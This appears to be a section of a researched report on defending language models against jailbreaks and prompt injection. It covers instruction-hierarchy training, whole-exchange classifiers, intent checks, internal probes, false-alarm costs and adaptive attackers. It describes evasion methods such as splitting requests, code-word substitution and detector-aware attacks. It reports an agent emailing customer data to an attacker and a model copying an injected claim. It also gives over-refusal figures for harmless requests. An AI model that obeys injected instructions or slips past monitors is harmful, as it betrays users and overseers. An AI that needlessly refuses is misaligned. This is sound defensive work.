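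After the dispute, Anthropic began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common way to rate jailbreaks. Its proposal has four scoring criteria.

| Criterion | A low score | A high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Other available tools can do the same | The attack greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | It works for a narrow task | It works for many different tasks |
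| Ease of use | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It requires specialist knowledge | It is already widely known |

An ordinary success rate measures only part of the third row. The plain claims of permission in the Talos logs would probably score high on the last two rows, because they take no skill and anyone can think of them. The proposal also suits jailbreaks better than leaks. No other model can supply "heron", and none of the four criteria measures the harm from losing it, which depends on what the word gives access to.

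## Can training or monitoring catch the redirection?

Training a model to rank instructions by their source makes it much harder to redirect. Monitors that check a reply together with the conversation catch attacks that are missed by filters that check each message separately. But attackers who know how a defence works can still get past it some of the time, and most defences block some honest requests.

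In the "heron" game, no single message needs to look harmful, so a filter that checks messages one at a time can miss the attack. For example, if the user asks whether the word is a bird, the reply "yes" looks harmless by itself but gives away part of the secret. A defence has to consider the question, the rules of the game and the company's order together.

### Training models to rank instructions

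Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe how OpenAI trains models to do this. They treat each source of instructions as allowing some replies and ruling out others. Start with every possible reply and take the sources in order, from the highest-ranking down. If $R$ is the set of replies still permitted and $A$ is the set that the next source allows, the permitted set becomes

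$$R' = \begin{cases} R \cap A & \text{if at least one reply is in both sets} \\ R & \text{if none is} \end{cases}$$

A lower-ranking instruction applies only if some reply can satisfy it along with every instruction above it. The company's order rules out any reply that reveals its code word, "heron". A request to play a guessing game is compatible with that order, because the model can play with "kettle". If a further rule requires the word to be the company's code word, the model isn't permitted to reveal it, so it should ignore that rule but can keep playing.

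To train the model, Guo and colleagues wrote simple tasks in which a high-ranking message sets a rule, such as keeping a PIN secret. A second model, with no safety guardrails, wrote messages that conflicted with the rule, tested them on the model in training and revised them based on which ones worked. A short program then checked whether each reply followed the rule, and reinforcement learning rewarded the replies that did.

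The training raised GPT-5 mini's average score on 16 tests of resistance from 84.1% to 94.1%. In one test, which resembles a lesson frame, the system prompt contains the answer to a maths problem and a user tries to get it from the model, which is allowed to give hints. The model already withheld the answer 96% of the time, and training raised this to 99%.

In a harder test, 127 people could revise their attacks after each reply and earned bonuses for succeeding. Each assignment gave one person one type of task and one system to attack. In the last row of the table, the trained model also checked its own replies for violations.

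| System | Average attempts per assignment | Successful attempts | Successful assignments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 33 | 1.5% | 36.2% |
| After training | 52 | 0.4% | 11.7% |
| After training, with the extra check | 43 | 0.2% | 7.1% |

Training clearly helped, since people succeeded less often even though they tried harder. But most combinations of task and system had about 17 attackers, so the share of combinations that at least one person broke was probably higher than the figures in the last column.

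The same training also reduced unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7% when the system prompt contained a safety policy. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) explains the reasoning behind this approach, which is that a jailbreak, like a prompt injection, can be a failure to put a higher-ranking instruction first. If the policy forbids weapon-making instructions, a game that requires them conflicts with the policy just as a demand for "heron" conflicts with the company's order. Guo and colleagues had left jailbreaks out of the training tasks because a simple program can't grade them, so the model must have generalised from other kinds of conflict. This suggests the training may also help against attacks with unfamiliar frames, although the result doesn't show the effect on games or stories separately.

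A model can also learn a bad shortcut, such as refusing whenever someone mentions a password. To prevent this, some training tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, including requests for a password that the system prompt described as not confidential. Without these tasks, the average resistance score rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for answering harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness in safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. Even with these tasks, training reduced how often a judge preferred the model's ordinary answers to those of OpenAI's older o1 model, from 71% to 66% of the time.

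It also matters which conflicts a model is trained on. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) divides a task into goals and constraints. An order to keep "heron" secret is a constraint, whereas an injected instruction to do a different job sets a competing goal. The paper reports that training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA contained no conflicts between two goals. Adding such conflicts to the existing sets improved how well two small open models ranked instructions, including on realistic tasks that they hadn't seen in training.

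Another method, from *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025), trains a model to work out how its instructions relate before it starts the task. Guo and colleagues argue that a similar approach based on fixed attacks is less demanding and more likely to cause needless refusals. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a few fixed ranks for instructions don't suit agents that take instructions from many tools and other agents, and proposes letting developers set the ranks while the system is running.

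### Finishing the task without the extra effect

The best response to a second-instruction suffix is usually to do the legitimate task and ignore the added instruction. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) therefore scores the user's task and the attacker's task separately. An agent that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, but it would complete none of the user's tasks.

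*SecPO* (2026) uses adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them, and compares the result with Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence. In one example, a user asked for a financial report and an injection added a made-up claim that Tesla's shares had no chance of falling. The Meta-SecAlign model copied the claim, while the SecPO model wrote the report without it. In another, the Meta-SecAlign model emailed a customer's identity to the attacker while reviewing the customer's case, and the SecPO model finished the same review without doing so. These are selected examples, so they show the intended behaviour but not how often it occurs.

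### Classifiers that judge the whole exchange

A separate classifier can look for a redirection that the model has missed. Anthropic's earlier system had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past it. Some attackers split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces and had the model put them together. Others had the model replace sensitive chemical names with innocent words, so the reply made sense only to someone who had seen the prompt.

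Anthropic's newer "exchange classifier" checks the reply as the model writes it, together with the preceding conversation. Such a classifier could connect the answer "yes" with the question about a bird. Anthropic trained its version to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a company that wanted to protect "heron" would need one trained on its own rule.

Paid testers tried to get past several versions of the system. The table shows the number of serious attacks, meaning those that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. An answer counted if it met at least half as many grading criteria as an unprotected model's answer.

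| System | Attempts | Serious attacks found | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap exchange classifier, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Internal probe, then a stronger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

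The counts are small, so the differences between individual systems are uncertain. At the oldest system's rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four serious attacks, and finding only two could easily be luck. The three newer systems together had 8 serious attacks in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the oldest system's rate. This is better evidence of an improvement, although Anthropic changed the questions and bonuses between some of the tests.

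No attack in the paid tests of the final system got detailed answers to all eight questions. But expert testers outside the bonus programme found universal jailbreaks for the version in the third row, using automated tools and substantial effort.

Anthropic compares the final refusal rate of 0.05% with 0.38% for an earlier published system. The improvement looks smaller in the table, where Anthropic's own rebuilt version of the older design refused 0.073% of requests. The final rate is still low, at 500 refusals per million requests, and some of the refused requests may have been real attacks. Refusals probably fall unevenly across users, because the internal probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did. Chemistry teachers and students may be refused more often than average.

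A monitor can also advise the model instead of blocking the request. *Safety Context Injection* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence against harmful requests hidden in lessons and role-play. An outside model blocks clearly dangerous prompts and puts a short risk report in front of the others, so the protected model can continue a story while leaving out a dangerous part. The method reduced successful attacks across five kinds of jailbreak. A faster version checks the prompt in one pass, and a slower one uses an agent to gather evidence from long or disguised prompts.

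### Checking which instruction the model intends to follow

Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis*, argue that a malicious instruction matters only if the model intends to follow it. Many detectors flag any text that looks like an instruction, such as a professor's email explaining how to submit homework, even if the model would only summarise it.

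The defence IntentGuard makes a reasoning model list the instructions it plans to follow, both before and after it reasons. Software then looks for each instruction in the input. If one came from an untrusted document, the system either asks the user to confirm it or hides the suspicious passage and runs the model again.

In a test with web pages, IntentGuard reduced the success rate of an adaptive attack from 100% to 8.5% on Qwen3-32B and from 72.6% to 10.9% on gpt-oss-20B. It raised no false alarms on harmless tasks and made the agents less useful in only one of the settings tested. But it depends on the model listing its real intentions and on the system correctly identifying which text to trust. In the "heron" game, every instruction comes from the user, who is normally trusted, so IntentGuard would not flag the attack unless it also compared the user's instructions with the company's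 order.

*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) starts from the agent's action and uses the model's attention to find the passages that most influenced it. Another model then uses the user's task and a set of written rules to decide whether those passages contain an injection. A rule can cover content as well as actions, so the monitor might detect an advert that an attacker had added to an email to the right person. Controls on where information flows would allow that email.

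On the AgentDojo benchmark, AgentWatcher reduced attack success from 22% to 1% or less. The agent completed 71% of its tasks, compared with 73% without the monitor. Other detectors reduced task completion much more. On a web-browsing benchmark, PIGuard reduced attack success from 31% to 13%, but the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell from 99% to 8%.

Giving a detector more context can make it worse. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested a small classifier called Sheltron with and without the user's request. Adding the request raised the share of clean tool outputs that Sheltron wrongly flagged from 10.6% to 26.0% in AgentDojo and from 4.4% to 69.7% in another benchmark. Sheltron's documentation doesn't mention including the request, so its training may not have prepared it for the extra text.

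Larger language models that knew the user's task caught 54% to 78% of injections when researchers set the false alarm rate at 1%. But a detector's catch rate depended on the kind of attack. A judge based on Qwen caught 69% and 61% of two kinds of code attack but only 1% of injections related to the user's task, while Sheltron caught 87% of the latter. The hardest attacks for most detectors asked for a harmless extra task unrelated to the user's, which is the plainest kind of second-instruction suffix. PIGuard caught 93% of these, another detector caught 39%, and the rest caught 20% or less.

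### Why known-answer checks miss a second task

A known-answer check gives a model a task with one correct answer and treats a wrong answer as a sign of tampering. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that screens documents before an assistant reads them. A separate model is told to repeat a random string and ignore the document that follows. If it doesn't repeat the string, the system assumes it followed an instruction in the document instead.

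Checking whether a model still repeats a given string can catch an injection that replaces the original task, but it may miss a task-preserving attack. The checking model could repeat the string and also obey the document, just as an assistant can explain why geese fly in a V and then write "heron". A check that looks only for the string would then mark the document as clean. Chang and colleagues point out that a review of an agent's actions also has to look for extra effects.

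A check that accepts only the exact string would catch some visible additions. But the checking model has a different task from the assistant and may not be the same model, so its behaviour only imperfectly predicts what the assistant will do with the same document.

DataSentinel, an improved version of the check, uses a model trained to be especially easy to distract. It was almost perfect against standard attacks, but it detected as few as 1.5% of attacks when Choudhary and colleagues tested it with an attacker who knew about the check. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, it reduced attack success on AgentDojo only from 22% to 13% or 14%. On the web-browsing benchmark, it reduced success on ordinary tasks from 99% to 42%.

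### Reading signals from the model itself

The role-play experiments described earlier suggest that a frame can leave a model's internal sign of harm in place while weakening that sign's effect on the answer. A monitor that reads the sign might therefore detect an attack that the model fails to refuse.

The final Anthropic system starts with a probe that reads the model's hidden states as it writes. Training such a probe is difficult because an honest game and an attack can begin in exactly the same way. If the developers labelled every word of an attack as harmful, the probe would learn to suspect the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each position in a conversation a weight:

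$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

Here $\bar z_t$ is the probe's score at position $t$, averaged over 16 tokens, and a higher score means more suspicion. They set $\tau$, which controls how strongly the weights favour high scores, to 1. If a conversation had only two positions, the opening of a game with a score of −3 and the disclosure with a score of 2, their weights would be about 0.7% and 99.3%. Training would concentrate on the disclosure, and the probe could still give the opening a low score.

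A company can also look for a signal without access to hidden states. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Model's Tell*, add a sentence of their own after the user's message and measure how likely the model finds each of its tokens. One version reads "Based on the above, I will give my system prompt." For a sentence with tokens $z_1, \ldots, z_T$ after input $x$, they record

$$\ell_t = \log P(z_t \mid x, z_1, \ldots, z_{t-1})$$

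A very small neural network turns these numbers into a risk score before the model starts its reply. The check adds about 10 milliseconds on an 8-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 11 open models with attacks that weren't in its training data, and its AUROC was between 0.944 and 0.996. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless message, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

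Harmless requests that resembled attacks were harder. Some of the 550 examples asked the model to reproduce exactly an email that the user had supplied. Rewording the added sentence as "The user asks me to reproduce the system prompt" changed the results considerably.

| Model | Attacks detected, original wording | Attacks detected, new wording | False alarms, original wording | False alarms, new wording |
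|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 84.9% | 95.8% | 22.2% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.6% | 89.5% | 5.6% | 8.9% |

The new wording caught more attacks on both models, but it reduced false alarms on GLM-5.2 and increased them on Llama. A company would need to test the wording on its own model. The tests also paired each secret with a single message, so they don't show whether the score would rise when a player gives up after a long game.

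Long conversations can be much harder for a detector of this kind. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested GradSafe, which reads gradients. It pairs a user's message with the start of a compliant reply and calculates how training on that reply would change certain parameters of the model. It then compares the direction of this change with the average direction for known harmful requests:

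$$S(x) = \cos\left(\nabla_{\theta_S}\mathcal{L}(x \oplus t, t), \mathbf{g}_{\text{unsafe}}\right)$$

In this formula, $x$ is the user's text, $t$ is the start of the reply, and $\oplus$ joins them. $\mathcal{L}$ measures how unlikely the model finds $t$, $\theta_S$ is the set of chosen parameters, and $\mathbf{g}_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the average harmful direction. A score near 1 means the two directions are very similar.

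Sheta and colleagues tested how well the detector GradSafe could distinguish 537 jailbreak conversations written by people from other conversations. For groups of three user messages, its AUROC was 0.98 against harmless conversations written by an AI model but 0.76 against 2,000 real conversations. A cut-off that flagged 8.7% of the AI-written conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones. Some of the real conversations did contain jailbreak attempts, but a detector that flags nine in ten would still be unusable.

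Adding context made the detector less accurate on Llama 3.1 8B. Its AUROC was 0.81 when it scored each user message separately and 0.74 when it scored all of them together. Sheta and colleagues think harmless messages dilute the signal. Qwen2.5 7B showed the opposite pattern, so the best amount of context may depend on the model, but its results were close to chance throughout.

On successful Crescendo attacks, the detector did no better than chance when it scored each message separately (AUROC 0.50). When it scored messages in groups of three, the AUROC fell to 0.31, which means it usually rated the attacks as safer than ordinary conversations. The detector processed only the users' messages, but much of the harmful material in these attacks appears in the model's replies. A monitor for the "heron" game has a better chance if it also processes the assistant's answers and is given the company's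 order.

### The cost to honest users

False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are attacks, and a detector catches 90% of them with a false alarm rate of 1%. It catches 90 attacks but also flags 999 harmless conversations, about 11 for each attack it catches. A detector that does well in a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless requests may therefore raise too many false alarms to use in a product.

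Mistaken refusals would mostly affect people whose honest work resembles an attack. Novelists write violent scenes, game players invent rules, teachers ask for full explanations, and security workers need to understand how break-ins happen. A tutoring service or writing tool needs its own tests with such users, because their refusal rate could be high even when the average across all traffic is low.

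A defence can also block honest work when it correctly detects an attack. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, point out that models ignore many injections without any help. Suppose 100 users each ask for a summary of a page that contains an injection, and the model would obey only five of the injections. A system that rejects all 100 pages prevents five attacks but refuses 95 summaries that would have been fine. Qin and colleagues measure this kind of over-refusal as

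$$\text{FPR-S} = \frac{\text{rejected inputs whose injection would have failed}}{\text{all inputs whose injection would have failed}}$$

In the example, this is 95 out of 95, or 100%. The defence uses one probe to predict whether an injection is present and another to predict whether the model will obey it, and it rejects the input only if both predictions are positive. Both probes measure how the model divides its attention between the developer's instructions and the outside text. The defence greatly reduced over-refusal on six open models, but it could let a real attack through if the second probe wrongly predicts that the model won't obey the injection.

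Honest users also lose less if an alarm doesn't automatically lead to a refusal. The Anthropic probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the full system refused only 0.05%. IntentGuard can ask the user to confirm an instruction.

### Attackers who adapt, and defences in layers

Published defences often look much weaker when attackers can adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues cited by Kang and colleagues, describes adaptive attacks that bypassed defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. Known-answer detection also failed almost completely against attackers who adapted to it. Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against a fixed copy of their improved GPT-5 mini, and the attacker's success rate started low but rose during training.

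Zhang and colleagues tested their added-sentence check with an automated attacker that had full access to the model and, in some tests, to the detector. The table shows how often attacks made Llama 3.1 8B reveal at least half of its system prompt.

| Sentences the attacker tried to evade | Sentences the defender used | Leaks with no detector | Leaks that got past the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One | 46.9% | 10.2% |
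| The first | The first | 29.9% | 27.5% |
| The first | Both | 29.9% | 0.7% |
| Both | Both | 24.0% | 5.9% |

A single sentence was almost useless against an attacker who had prepared for it. Adding a second sentence that the attacker didn't know about stopped nearly every leak, and it still helped when the attacker prepared for both. Trying to evade the detector also made the attacks worse at extracting the prompt, as the falling rates in the third column show. This supports the defenders' usual reply that layers make attacks harder even if each layer is imperfect. Zhang and colleagues caution that an attacker who keeps adapting might do better.

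Combining detectors helps most when they miss different attacks. If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, 10% do. Cunningham and colleagues found that their internal probe and an outside classifier made less similar mistakes than two outside classifiers did, and that the combination worked better than either alone.

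Adding layers doesn't always help, however. Guo and colleagues tried several simple measures, such as repeating the higher-ranking order after the user's message. Some of these made the original GPT-5 mini more resistant with little loss of ability. On the trained model, some measures brought small gains in resistance but larger losses of ability, and others reduced both. Checking the output slowed down the attacking model, so tests with a fixed list of attacks can understate a layer's value.

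All the defences in this section depend on a model or classifier judging correctly. A limit in the surrounding software, such as keeping "heron" out of the assistant's context, still works when that judgement is wrong.
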